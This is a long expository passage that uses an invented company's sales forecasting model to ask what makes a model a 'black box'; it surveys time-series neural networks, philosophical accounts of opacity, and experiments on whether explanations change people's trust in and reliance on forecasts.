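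Partial knowledge can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

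### Neural networks that forecast

Companies can now use large neural networks for sales forecasts too. Two of the best known are Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Their developers have published the parameters, so anyone can download and inspect them.

Chronos and TimesFM are *pretrained*, meaning they were trained in advance on huge collections of time series from many fields. An analyst fits an ARIMA model to the company's own sales history, but can enter that history into either pretrained model and get a forecast without fitting anything.

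The original version of Chronos, from 2024, treats forecasting much like predicting the next word. Suppose sales in the last three months were 100, 110 and 120 boxes. Chronos first divides them by their average size, 110, which gives 0.91, 1 and 1.09. It then assigns each number to one of about 4,000 narrow bins, which play the role of words and, for this product, are each less than one box wide. A language model computes the probability of each bin coming next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats this for the following month. After many such runs, the analyst has a range of possible futures and can use the middle one as the forecast. Later versions skip the bins and compute the range directly.

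TimesFM does not use bins. Its original version splits the history into stretches of 32 values, passes them through a network with about 200 million parameters, and outputs up to 128 future values at once.

The analyst can explain the scaling, the bins and the random draws to the managers in ten minutes, but nobody can fully explain how the network turns a sales history into probabilities. The network also has no counterpart to the 0.3 that the analyst could justify with a spreadsheet of past errors. If it predicts a drop in January, the analyst cannot say which series in its training data led to that prediction.

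Researchers have begun to look inside these networks. Michał Wiliński and colleagues, in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), studied several of them, including Chronos. They found that neighboring layers often represent the data in nearly the same way, so some layers are redundant. They also located directions in the networks' internal activity that correspond to trends and repeating cycles. By adding to the activity along such a direction, they could make a network forecast a trend absent from the data it had received. This is good evidence that the networks represent trends in a form people can recognize, but it doesn't give the managers a list of reasons for a particular forecast.

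Annan Yu and colleagues (2025) found that much of Chronos's internal calculation is simpler than the model's size suggests. They compressed the network so that it used about four-fifths less memory without losing accuracy, but it would still be far too large for a person to work through.

*Context parroting* (Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin, 2025) studies such networks from the outside, by comparing their forecasts with those of a very simple rule. The rule finds an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest one and copies what came next. On a range of physical systems, many of them chaotic, the networks often seemed to be doing something similar, but the rule's forecasts were more accurate.

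The networks may forecast sales differently, because sales are not a chaotic physical system, but the analyst could check. If the network's forecast for December closely follows the pattern of an earlier December, the analyst can show the managers both on one chart, then change the earlier December's figures to see whether the forecast changes too.

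## Is the managers' model a black box? The arguments

The managers' sales model is a small ARIMA model with four coefficients. Its files are in a shared folder, and the analyst can explain the calculation but the managers can't. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model is a black box, because they disagree about what must be true of a model, or of the people who use it, for the label to apply.

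### Three positions

On the *user view*, the managers are right to call the model a black box:

1. A black box is a system whose workings the person facing it cannot explain.
2. The managers cannot explain the sales model.
3. So the model is a black box to the managers.

On the *expert view*, they are wrong:

1. A black box is a model that nobody can explain, even with full access to its code, parameters and data.
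2. The analyst can explain the sales model.
3. So the model is not a black box. It is merely unfamiliar to the managers.

On the *relative view*, they haven't finished their sentence:

1. To call a system a black box is to claim that someone cannot explain it.
2. Some people can explain a system that others can't, and different obstacles stop different people.
3. So "the model is a black box" is incomplete until the speaker says to whom, and for what reason.

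All three views have support in print. Merriam-Webster's narrower definition favors the user view, since it mentions only the user. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) takes the expert view, reserving "black-box systems" for those whose learned logic resists meaningful inspection even by experts. Zednik applies the relative view to opacity, holding that a computing system is never opaque in itself. Some definitions combine views. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but "not understandable by humans". The managers' model is a black box under this definition because it meets the first condition, though not the second.

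Two of the premises are about the company. One is that the managers *cannot* explain the model, not just that they haven't tried. Beisbart argues that ignorance counts as opacity only if there is a barrier to knowing, and the definition in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) also requires a barrier. Never having opened the shared folder is not a barrier, but being unable to read the notation in it is. The managers in the example would not understand the files, so the premise is true of them, although the barrier is low.

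The claim that the analyst can explain the model also needs checking, because knowing every step of a calculation may not be enough to explain it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a huge simulation. She may still not understand the simulation, because she may not see which earlier steps pushed a variable above 1, or what would have happened if one step had gone wrong. The analyst does better, because with four coefficients it is easy to work out what the forecast would have been if earlier sales had been different.

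The premises about the company are therefore true, and the definitions have to carry the argument.

### Calculators and car engines

If a black box is anything its user cannot explain, most people own dozens of them. Few shop assistants could explain how a cash register adds, and few drivers could explain how their engine times its fuel injection. This definition applies equally to a pocket calculator and a neural network, so it seems too broad to support the complaint the managers want to make.

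Defenders of the user view can accept that calculators are black boxes. Writers on cybernetics said the same about bicycles, and sociologists of science use the phrase as broadly. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) begins with a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who switches on an Eclipse computer in 1985 and calls up a picture of the DNA double helix. The computer and the double helix are both black boxes to the programmer, who needs to know only what goes in and what comes out. Neither was settled at first. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick couldn't tell whether DNA had two strands or three, and in 1980 engineers were still struggling to debug the Eclipse prototype.

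So it isn't absurd to call a calculator a black box. This reply defends the definition, but it means that calling something a black box is no longer a complaint. Latour's programmer isn't unhappy about the computer, and uses it without questioning it because the arguments about it are over. If the sales model is a black box only in that sense, the label gives the company no reason to change anything.

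Cybernetics also offers less support than it seems to. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) takes a much stricter definition from the classical literature: no observer can take a black box apart or have more definite information about it than a record of its inputs and outputs. A calculator is not a black box in this sense, because people can take it apart. The managers' model isn't one either. Oddly, neither is a neural network with published parameters, since engineers can inspect every parameter.

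A better repair is to call a model a black box only for people who need to explain it and can't. A shop assistant who doubts the cash register can add up the prices by hand, and nobody will ask how the circuits work. But a manager who orders materials for 106 boxes may have to defend the order. Under this rule, most calculators no longer count as black boxes. The label also comes to depend on a person's job, which brings the user view close to the relative view.

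### A simple model that someone keeps secret

Secret models are a problem for the expert view. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool that American courts use. Suppose a company sold those three rules to the courts without showing them to anyone. On the expert view, they would not be a black box, because anyone who saw them could easily explain them. A defendant who was refused bail because of the rules would find that hard to accept.

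The obvious reply is to make secrecy a separate ground for calling a model a black box, as Rudin's definition does. This classifies the three rules correctly, but it makes the definition depend on the person, because a secret is always kept from someone. The company's own programmers, for example, can read the rules. The managers may then ask why rules locked in a folder count as a black box for them, while a model they can open but can't understand does not.

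A defender of the expert view can reply that the managers could end their ignorance by learning some statistics, while the defendant can do nothing about the company's silence. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But the difference is in what stops each person from understanding, and under the relative view speakers are already expected to say what that is.

"Nobody can explain it" also has no exact cutoff. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* places the boundary between black-box systems and inspectable "glass-box" ones on a spectrum of complexity, and San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. This isn't a serious objection, since people use "tall" and "bald" without a cutoff. The vagueness matters only for models near the boundary, and the managers' model is far from it. Rudin cites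 the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and the managers' model has only four coefficients.

### To whom, and for what reason?

One complaint about the relative view is that it spoils a useful warning. A director who skims a list of proposed purchases will notice the words "black box" but may skip a longer note explaining that the planning department cannot explain the system. However, people use other relative terms without such notes. They say that arsenic is poisonous without adding "to humans", even though whether a substance is poisonous can depend on the species, as with chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs but harmless to humans.

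Beisbart suggests that when a speaker calls something "opaque" without saying to whom, we can by default take the claim to be about a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. Beisbart is writing about simulations so complex that the choice between the two makes no difference, but it does make a difference for the sales model. A scientist of average ability could probably follow the model after a short look at a textbook, while many people picked at random could not. A short warning is useful only if its writers and readers have the same default in mind.

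A more serious complaint is that the relative view may hide the difference between ignorance that teaching can remove and ignorance that it can't. "It is a black box to the managers" is true of the ARIMA model and would also be true of a neural network. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* separates systems that are opaque in practice, to users who lack some ability, from those that are opaque in principle, to both users and developers. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning isn't caused by a person's limitations and wouldn't change if those limitations did. If Alvarado is right, asking "to whom?" can mislead, because it suggests that opacity always comes from somebody's lack of knowledge.

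The relative view also calls for a reason why the users can't explain the model, although its premises don't strictly show that one is necessary. "Anna can't open the door" is a complete statement even if nobody knows whether the door is locked or stuck, and so is "the managers can't explain the model". The case for adding the reason is practical, since the remedy depends on it and a key won't help with a door that is stuck. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* distinguishes eight sources of opacity, grouped as architectural, analytical and socio-technical, and proposes initial measures against each.

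Giving the reason each model is a black box distinguishes the two. The ARIMA model is a black box to the managers because they haven't learned to read it, while the neural network is a black box to everyone because nobody knows what its parameters do together. A careless speaker can leave out the reason, but can also leave out "even with full access", which makes the expert view no clearer than this one.

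The relative view can also be abused. Greif points out that people expect different things from a model, and that there is often no universal standard for which of its elements a person needs to recognize. A manager who dislikes the forecasts could therefore keep asking for more detail and calling the model a black box. The company can limit this by agreeing beforehand on what would count as an explanation, such as one that lets the manager work out the forecast for a month they haven't seen.

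### Six cases

The three positions give different verdicts when the example changes.

**The managers take a two-day course.** Afterwards they can calculate a forecast and say how it would change if sales had been lower. On the user view, the model was a black box to them before the course and isn't afterwards, although its coefficients haven't changed. This is possible because, on that view, a model is a black box to particular people. If twelve of the fifteen managers pass and three don't, it is still a black box to those three. On the expert view, the course didn't change the model's status, because the analyst could explain it all along.

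**Suppose the analyst leaves and the documentation is lost.** The program still runs on the company's server, but nobody there knows what it calculates. The managers are clearly worse off, because they no longer have anyone to ask. On the user view, though, nothing has changed for them, because they couldn't explain the model before either.

On the expert view, the model is still not a black box, because a statistician who had the program could find out how it works, even though nobody can explain it today. With the simplest version of the model, ARIMA(0,1,1) with its parameter at 0.7, the statistician could enter an invented sales history, raise the latest month by 10 boxes, and see the forecast rise by 3. Raising the month before by 10 instead would add 2.1, and raising the month before that would add about 1.5. Each effect is 0.7 times the previous one, which is the pattern that exponential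 smoothing with a weight of 0.3 produces. With four coefficients, the statistician would need more trials.

**A vendor hides the same ARIMA model.** The company now rents its forecasts, and the contract forbids anyone to inspect the software. On the user view, the model is a black box. On the expert view, it is one only if secrecy can make a model a black box. On the relative view, it is a black box to the managers and the analyst, because the vendor won't disclose it, but not to the vendor. The analyst could try the statistician's experiment if the vendor accepts invented sales histories, but the vendor has a motive for refusing. Rudin observes that companies that charge for individual predictions could lose their profits if customers used a simple, open model instead. Few customers would keep paying for this vendor's forecasts once they had seen the model's four coefficients.

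**A linear model with a million coefficients is the hardest case for the expert view.** Søgaard would call such a model opaque because of its size alone. But even Susan's difficulties partly disappear when a model is linear. If the price of one product rises by a dollar, the forecast changes by that price's coefficient, whatever the other inputs are. The analyst can also add up the contributions in groups and report, for example, that the weather terms added 4 boxes and the price terms added 2. Those subtotals are exact, and a manager can remember them. A complete account would still be too long for anyone to keep in mind, so the model is best described as a borderline case. It is opaque as a whole, but the effect of any one input is easy to find.

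A neural network has published weights, so anyone can download its parameters. The managers can't explain the network, nobody else can explain it fully, and more access won't help, so it is a black box on all three views. Zednik notes that developers typically have the values of all the parameters, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation.

**The managers get a false explanation that satisfies them.** A consultant tells them that the model averages the last three months' sales. Those sales were 96, 102 and 120 boxes, and their average, 106, matches the model's forecast. The managers stop complaining. The next month the company sells 110 boxes. The three-month average is now about 110.7, but the model, in its simplest version, forecasts 107.2.

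On the user view, the model was a black box to the managers throughout, because they could never explain it correctly, but during that month they would have denied it. So asking them can't establish whether they understand a model, and the end of their complaints doesn't show that they do. Rudin gives a similar example from image recognition. Researchers often explain a network's answer with a map that highlights the parts of a picture the network relied on. For one picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map might well feel that it explained the answer.

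| Case | User view | Expert view | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day course | Yes before, no after | No | To the managers until they finish the course, for lack of training |
| Analyst leaves, documentation lost | Yes | No, if someone could still work it out | To everyone at the company, because the records are gone |
| Vendor hides the ARIMA model | Yes | No, unless secrecy counts | To the company but not the vendor, because of secrecy |
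| Linear model with a million coefficients | Yes | Borderline | To everyone as a whole, because of its size; not to the analyst who asks about one input |
| Neural network with published weights | Yes | Yes | To everyone, because nobody knows what the weights do together |
| False explanation | Yes, though the managers would deny it | No | To the managers, because someone misled them |

The answer under the user view is a plain "yes" in four very different situations and a qualified "yes" in the other two, so a director learns almost nothing from the label alone about what to do. A "yes" under the expert view is more informative, because it means that neither a course nor a copy of the code will solve the problem. But the expert view's answer is "no" even for a company that has lost all knowledge of its own model. The entries for the relative view are longer, and each indicates a next step.

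The relative view therefore seems the best of the three. On this view, the model is a black box to the managers, because they haven't learned to read it, but not to the analyst. A writer who has room for "black box" but not for "to the managers" would do better to keep the term for models that nobody can explain, though many readers will still take it in the looser, dictionary sense.

### What the label does in a meeting

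At the monthly review, the analyst presents the forecast of 106 boxes and a manager says, "It's a black box." The manager may mean that they don't understand the calculation, that something is wrong with the model, or that they won't take responsibility for the production order that depends on it.

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a paper about autobiographies that language models generate, finds a similar mixture in public debate. The black box metaphor does "double duty", as a diagnosis that people don't know how an algorithm works and as a political criticism that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. People can accept the diagnosis and reject the criticism, but they can use the phrase without deciding whether they do.

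The analyst has to guess which of these the manager meant, and a wrong guess wastes the meeting. A chart of past forecast errors won't help a manager who wanted to know how the model arrived at 106, and a lesson on weighted averages will sound evasive to one who has noticed that the forecasts are always too low in spring.

Often the manager hasn't decided either, and moves from the report to the allegation without noticing. Written out, the argument goes like this:

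1. I do not understand how the model works.
2. So the model is a black box.
3. Nobody can check a black box.
4. A model that nobody can check is defective.
5. So the model is defective.

"Black box" changes its meaning between lines 2 and 3. Line 2 follows from line 1 only if the term means something the speaker can't explain, but line 3 is plausible only if it means something nobody can explain or something its owner won't let others inspect. Without the term, the step would read "I can't explain the model, so nobody can check it", but the analyst checks it every month.

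Line 1 is about the speaker and line 2 is about the model, but the wording makes this change easy to miss. "The model is a black box" has the same form as "the model is out of date", which describes a fault the model has no matter who is looking at it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* makes the related point that the black box metaphor presents algorithms as self-contained, opaque things, independent of human perception.

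The argument would fail even for a neural network. People can check a forecasting model without explaining it, by waiting a month and comparing the forecast with sales. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that people can trust a microscope before they have any understanding of how it works. Doboszewski and Elder make the same point about instruments in general, and argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable, provided that other methods independently check its results. So line 3 is doubtful on any reading, and a model that nobody can explain may still have nothing wrong with it.

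Line 1 does support a more modest conclusion, that the manager can't tell from knowledge of the workings whether the model is defective. Rudin warns that an overly complicated model may have flaws that nobody knows about, because it is hard to troubleshoot. FAITH, the market-share model that nobody at National Beverage could explain, had flaws of this kind. A manager's failure to understand a model is thus a good reason to ask for a test, but it is no substitute for the test's result.

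The company may also be using a good model badly. According to Rudin, when people can't see inside a model, they have trouble judging how far to adjust its output for information it lacks. The manager who adds 15 boxes for Christmas may be counting them twice, if the model already allows for Christmas. In that case the order is too large even though the model is sound, and the manager who complains that the model is a black box has identified the cause quite well.

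Analysts can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model is sound because they understand it. A model that forecasts the same sales as last month is easy to understand, but if a toy company sells 900 boxes in December, it will predict 900 for January, even though toy sales usually fall after Christmas.

People usually use the label in the third way, to refuse responsibility, after something has gone wrong. Suppose the company makes 106 boxes, sells 60, and the finance director asks why. If the manager replies that the model is a black box, that may fairly explain why the manager couldn't judge the forecast, but it doesn't explain why the manager approved the order.

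Müller argues that people who have no control over a system's output, such as a customer refused a credit card by a bank's system, are not responsible for it. This doesn't excuse the managers, because they can change the forecast before they sign it off. They would have a better excuse if the directors had forbidden them to change it.

Analysts, vendors and directors can also call a model a black box to avoid scrutiny. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* notes that opacity makes responsibility more contested. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability. It adds that even when nobody can explain an algorithm, its owners can often disclose useful information about it, such as its objectives and training data. A vendor who says that nobody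 could explain its software's forecasts may be telling the truth, or may be keeping a simple model with four coefficients secret. Either way, the company can ask what the software predicts, which sales records the vendor used to fit it, and how far its past forecasts were from actual sales.

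## Does understanding a model make people trust it?

Experiments only partly support the idea that people trust a model more once they understand it. When researchers explained a model to some people and not to others, those who got the explanation sometimes followed the model more, sometimes less, and often about as much as everyone else. The analyst in the invented company therefore can't assume that managers who understand the sales model will trust it and stop changing its forecasts.

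### Trust, reliance and two kinds of understanding

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems in real conversations, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. A manager can say "I trust the model" and still add 20% to every forecast. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. A manager with 40 products to sign off before lunch might use the model's forecasts without trusting it.

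*Show me the evidence* (2026) measured how much people said they trusted an AI system that helped them check facts, and how often they followed its recommendations. People who reported more trust followed the recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. One participant with little trust explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

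Understanding also needs two measures. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a model. Tested understanding is how well they do on tasks that require understanding it, such as working out what the model will predict next. The managers who accepted a consultant's false explanation of the sales model would have rated their understanding highly but failed a test of it. Felt understanding is much easier to measure, since a rating takes a few seconds, so many studies report only that.

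For reliance on forecasts, the usual measure is *weight on advice*. Researchers ask a person for a forecast, show them the model's, and ask for a final one. They then calculate:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (advice − initial forecast)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 boxes, sees the model's forecast of 140, and settles on 110. The weight is (110 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100), or 0.25, because the manager moved a quarter of the way towards the model's forecast. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the advice and 1 if the manager adopts it. The arithmetic is the same as in exponential smoothing, with the manager's own forecast in place of the last forecast and the model's advice in place of the latest sales.

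If the manager had expected 140 from the start, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers at the University of Cologne set the weight to 0 in such cases, so a person who agreed with the model all along counts as having ignored it. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 might mean that everyone went halfway or that half the people copied the advice and the other half ignored it. A high weight is desirable only if the advice is better than the person's own forecast.

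In many companies, managers see the model's forecast before making their own, so there is no initial forecast to put into the formula. Researchers who study that situation measure how often people change the model's forecast and by how much.

### When an explanation lowers reliance

The Cologne researchers had built a tool that helped a large equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The manufacturer explained the tool's method to its planners because it expected them to follow the recommendations more closely. The planners said they liked the explanation, but nobody knew whether it changed their decisions.

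Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, surveyed students in an operations management class. About 95% of respondents said they would want to know how an algorithm worked if it advised them. In an experiment in the same class, 541 students had to choose spare parts for bicycle repairs without exceeding a weight limit. An algorithm divided each part's chance of being needed by its weight, then recommended the parts with the highest ratios. Its recommendations were optimal for these problems. Students who got no explanation of the algorithm followed its advice completely in about 77% of rounds, compared with about 69% for students who got one. The students with the explanation also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable.

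The students wanted an explanation, but when they got one, they trusted the algorithm less and relied on it less. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with forecasts. Explaining a simple, optimal algorithm helped people understand it, but they valued its advice less, used it less, and made less accurate forecasts.

The 2021 paper's main experiment tested whether the algorithm's complexity mattered. The researchers recruited 509 people online, showed them ten periods of demand for each of ten products, and asked them to forecast the next period. Everyone then saw the same algorithmic forecasts and could revise their own. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced the advice. Another learned that it was the average of the last ten periods. A third group got an explanation of a neural network, with the calculations needed to reproduce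 its forecast. The researchers had trained such a network, and it gave the same forecasts as the average.

| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Perceived value of the advice (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecasts (units) | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

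At these weights, a person who expected 100 boxes and saw advice of 140 would forecast about 120 without an explanation, 115 after learning about the average, and 122 after learning about the network. The group that felt it understood the algorithm best relied on it least and made the worst forecasts. The algorithm's average error was 66.2 units, so all three groups would have done much better by copying it.

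The people who discounted the average may have been rational. The average was the best possible method because the researchers had generated demand that fluctuated around a constant level, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who thinks they see an upward trend in a chart and then learns that the algorithm ignores trends has a reason to trust it less.

*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, added an experiment in which new participants learned in advance that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level. Explaining the average still raised felt understanding, from 5.05 to 6.22, but weight on advice and accuracy were now similar with and without the explanation. People apparently don't penalize a simple method if they know that it suits the problem. The evidence for this isn't perfect, since it compares two experiments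 run more than a year apart.

In both experiments, people who thought the explained method was too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, while people who thought it was too complex did not. In the 2021 data, each step towards "too simple" on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop of about 15 percentage points in weight on advice. The experiments could not randomly assign these opinions, so some participants may have disliked the advice for other reasons and then called the method too simple.

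The analyst who describes the sales model to managers as a weighted average is giving them the kind of explanation that backfired in the Cologne research. If the researchers are right, the analyst should also show the managers why a weighted average is good enough for these products.

Other forecasting experiments found that explanations helped. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) reviews several. In a 2001 experiment, Lawrence and colleagues explained either the method behind a forecast or what the forecast meant for the series in question, and both kinds of explanation made people more confident and more willing to accept the forecast. Gönül and colleagues found in 2006 that long explanations in a confident tone were the most persuasive. This is slightly worrying, because an analyst can also write a long, confident explanation of a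 bad forecast. In a 1999 study of sales promotions, by contrast, short explanations made almost no difference.

### Impressed by what they cannot follow

The neural network explanation raised reliance even though people understood it less well than the average, perhaps because people expect algorithms to be complicated. Haubitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of respondents thought of an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations and only 14% as a single formula or piece of logic.

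People may also take difficulty as a sign of quality. Green and Armstrong, who favor simple forecasting methods, collected studies that could explain why clients resist such methods. In a 1973 study, "Dr. Fox" gave university faculty and staff a complex lecture that made no sense. They rated it highly, and some said they hadn't understood everything but the speaker certainly knew his stuff. In 1980, Armstrong found that academics thought more highly of a research paper's authors when the writing was harder to follow, even though the content was identical.

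Kimmo Eriksson's 2012 experiment is closer to the case of a forecasting model, because it used mathematics. Eriksson showed the abstracts of two published papers to 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and were used to reading research. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. The equation meant nothing there, but overall, people judged the abstract with the equation to be better.

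These studies measured what people thought of a lecture, an author or an abstract. None of them had people act on advice and then learn whether it was right. Managers who are impressed by a forecast they can't understand may be less impressed a month later, when they see the actual sales. Incomprehension also can't fully explain the Cologne result, because people who read about the neural network felt they understood the algorithm better than people who read nothing. Those readers may just have liked learning that the algorithm did a lot of work.

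### Showing people the parts of a sales forecast

Feddersen tested a different kind of explanation, the display that splits each sales forecast into parts. Prophet, a forecasting program, made the forecasts by adding these parts together. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, the display showed a level of 72 units, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 because it was a Monday, plus 43.1 for the holiday, which totals about 70.

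The participants were online workers in the United States who had jobs in management or sales or were studying for them. Each played a product manager and reviewed 14-day forecasts for three food products, with real sales data from Walmart. Feddersen built three versions of the software. The opaque version showed only past sales and the forecast. The transparent version also showed the forecast's parts. In the adjustable version, people could change the parts themselves, for example by redrawing the yearly cycle. In all three versions, they could drag the forecast for any day up or down before approving it.

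| | Opaque | Transparent | Transparent and adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Adjustment volume | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Share of forecasts adjusted | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Error relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Adjustment volume is the total size of a person's changes, divided by the total size of the changes that would have made the forecast perfect. If the model's forecasts for a product were off by a total of 100 units and a participant moved them by a total of 38, in whatever direction, the volume would be 0.38. A relative error of 1.07 means the participant's final forecasts had 7% more error than the model's.

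People who saw the parts changed the forecasts less, so by this measure they relied on the model more. Average error did not differ significantly between the groups, but errors varied least in the transparent group and most in the adjustable one. Many people in the adjustable group left forecasts alone, but the others could make very large changes with one mouse movement, and four of the five largest adjustments in the study came from that group.

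Satisfaction went the other way, with the lowest scores in the adjustable group and a statistically significant difference between that group and the opaque group. Feddersen's satisfaction score combined participants' ratings of their understanding of the model, the software's usefulness, the chance to use their intuition, and their contentment with the final forecasts. Some participants who saw the parts wrote that they could see the tool's value but needed more time or explanation. A former beverage sales manager found the exercise amusing because he had once run a similar model in his head.

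Surprisingly, the opaque group rated their understanding about as highly as the transparent group did, even though they had received no information about how the model worked. The averages in the paper's appendix are 4.44 for the opaque group, 4.57 for the transparent group and 3.70 for the adjustable group. Feddersen nevertheless writes that people who saw no explanation reported the highest understanding, and describes their attitude as "ignorance is bliss". Feddersen suggests that the complexity of the adjustable version made people realize what they didn't understand. If so, their lower ratings may have been more accurate, but we can't check this because Feddersen didn't test anyone's understanding.

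Feddersen acknowledges weaknesses in the experiment. Participants chose a version of the task without knowing how the versions differed. The opaque version was quicker and so paid more per hour, which may have attracted experienced workers who look for well-paid tasks. These workers would also have been the most likely to notice how the bonus worked. Participants earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they improved on the model, up to a dollar per product, and lost nothing if they made it worse. This encouraged everyone to adjust, and the opaque group gave the highest ratings of how much the bonus had motivated them. The difference in adjustments between the groups may therefore be partly due to who took part in each.

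The participants also knew nothing about the products beyond what the software showed them, whereas a real manager might know about a supply shortage or a planned promotion. Without such knowledge, the best strategy was usually to leave the forecast alone, but participants could do that either because they trusted the model or because they didn't want to make the effort to change it. One participant commented that the forecasts looked fine and that in practice she would simply have signed them off.

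### Do people who understand a model catch its mistakes?

Relying more on a model helps only when the model is right. One might expect people who understand a model to follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 people. Unlike Feddersen and the Cologne researchers, the team tested understanding directly. Participants looked at apartments on New York's Upper West Side, and a linear model predicted each one's selling price. Some people saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the coefficients and others couldn't. After rounding, the two models gave the same prediction for every apartment shown, so only the presentation differed.

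For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers had expected, people who could see the small model's two coefficients guessed its predictions best. By that measure they understood the model, but they didn't follow it any more closely than other participants did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

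The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartments, and two further experiments supported this. When people made their own estimate before they saw the model, those with a transparent model got better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

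The researchers also found that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw none. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it illustrates how a model can be fully open to someone who doesn't understand it.

The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee for pricing apartments they would never see. A sales manager who knows the products might notice an odd month regardless of what else is on the screen. But the experiment is still evidence against the idea that a manager who can reproduce a forecast will automatically notice when it is wrong.

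Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, ran an experiment in which 1,263 people made estimates with an algorithm's help. An explanation of how the algorithm worked helped people recognize its bias, but their decisions got worse. Seeing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. A company can give its managers that kind of feedback without explaining the algorithm, by showing them last month's forecast next to last month's sales.

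*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem with newer AI systems. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance can rise without better judgment, because if a system is right eight times out of ten, a person who follows it more often for no reason will make more good decisions.

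Explanations that merely sound good can do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining the reasoning, and so rely too much on the AI system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites a study in which citations increased people's trust even when the cited sources gave weak support.

### Control, human experts and visible errors

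Several things that have little to do with understanding also affect how much people rely on a forecast, including whether they had a say in it. In a 2002 experiment that Önkal and colleagues describe, Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes let some people choose the forecasting method and its parameters from a software package's options, while the software chose for the others. Those who had chosen went on to change 16% of the forecasts, and the others changed 37%.

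People who choose a method may learn something about it, so this could be partly an effect of understanding. But Lawrence and Low found in 1993 that users who hadn't helped develop a company's information system were more accepting of it if a colleague had, even though a colleague's involvement doesn't teach them how the system works.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested both control and transparency. Their study partly repeated a 2018 experiment in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Bohlen and colleagues asked 280 people to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. One group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or not use them at all,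 a second could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change it as much as they liked. Within each group, some people saw charts of how each input affected the prediction, and the rest were shown nothing about how the model worked.

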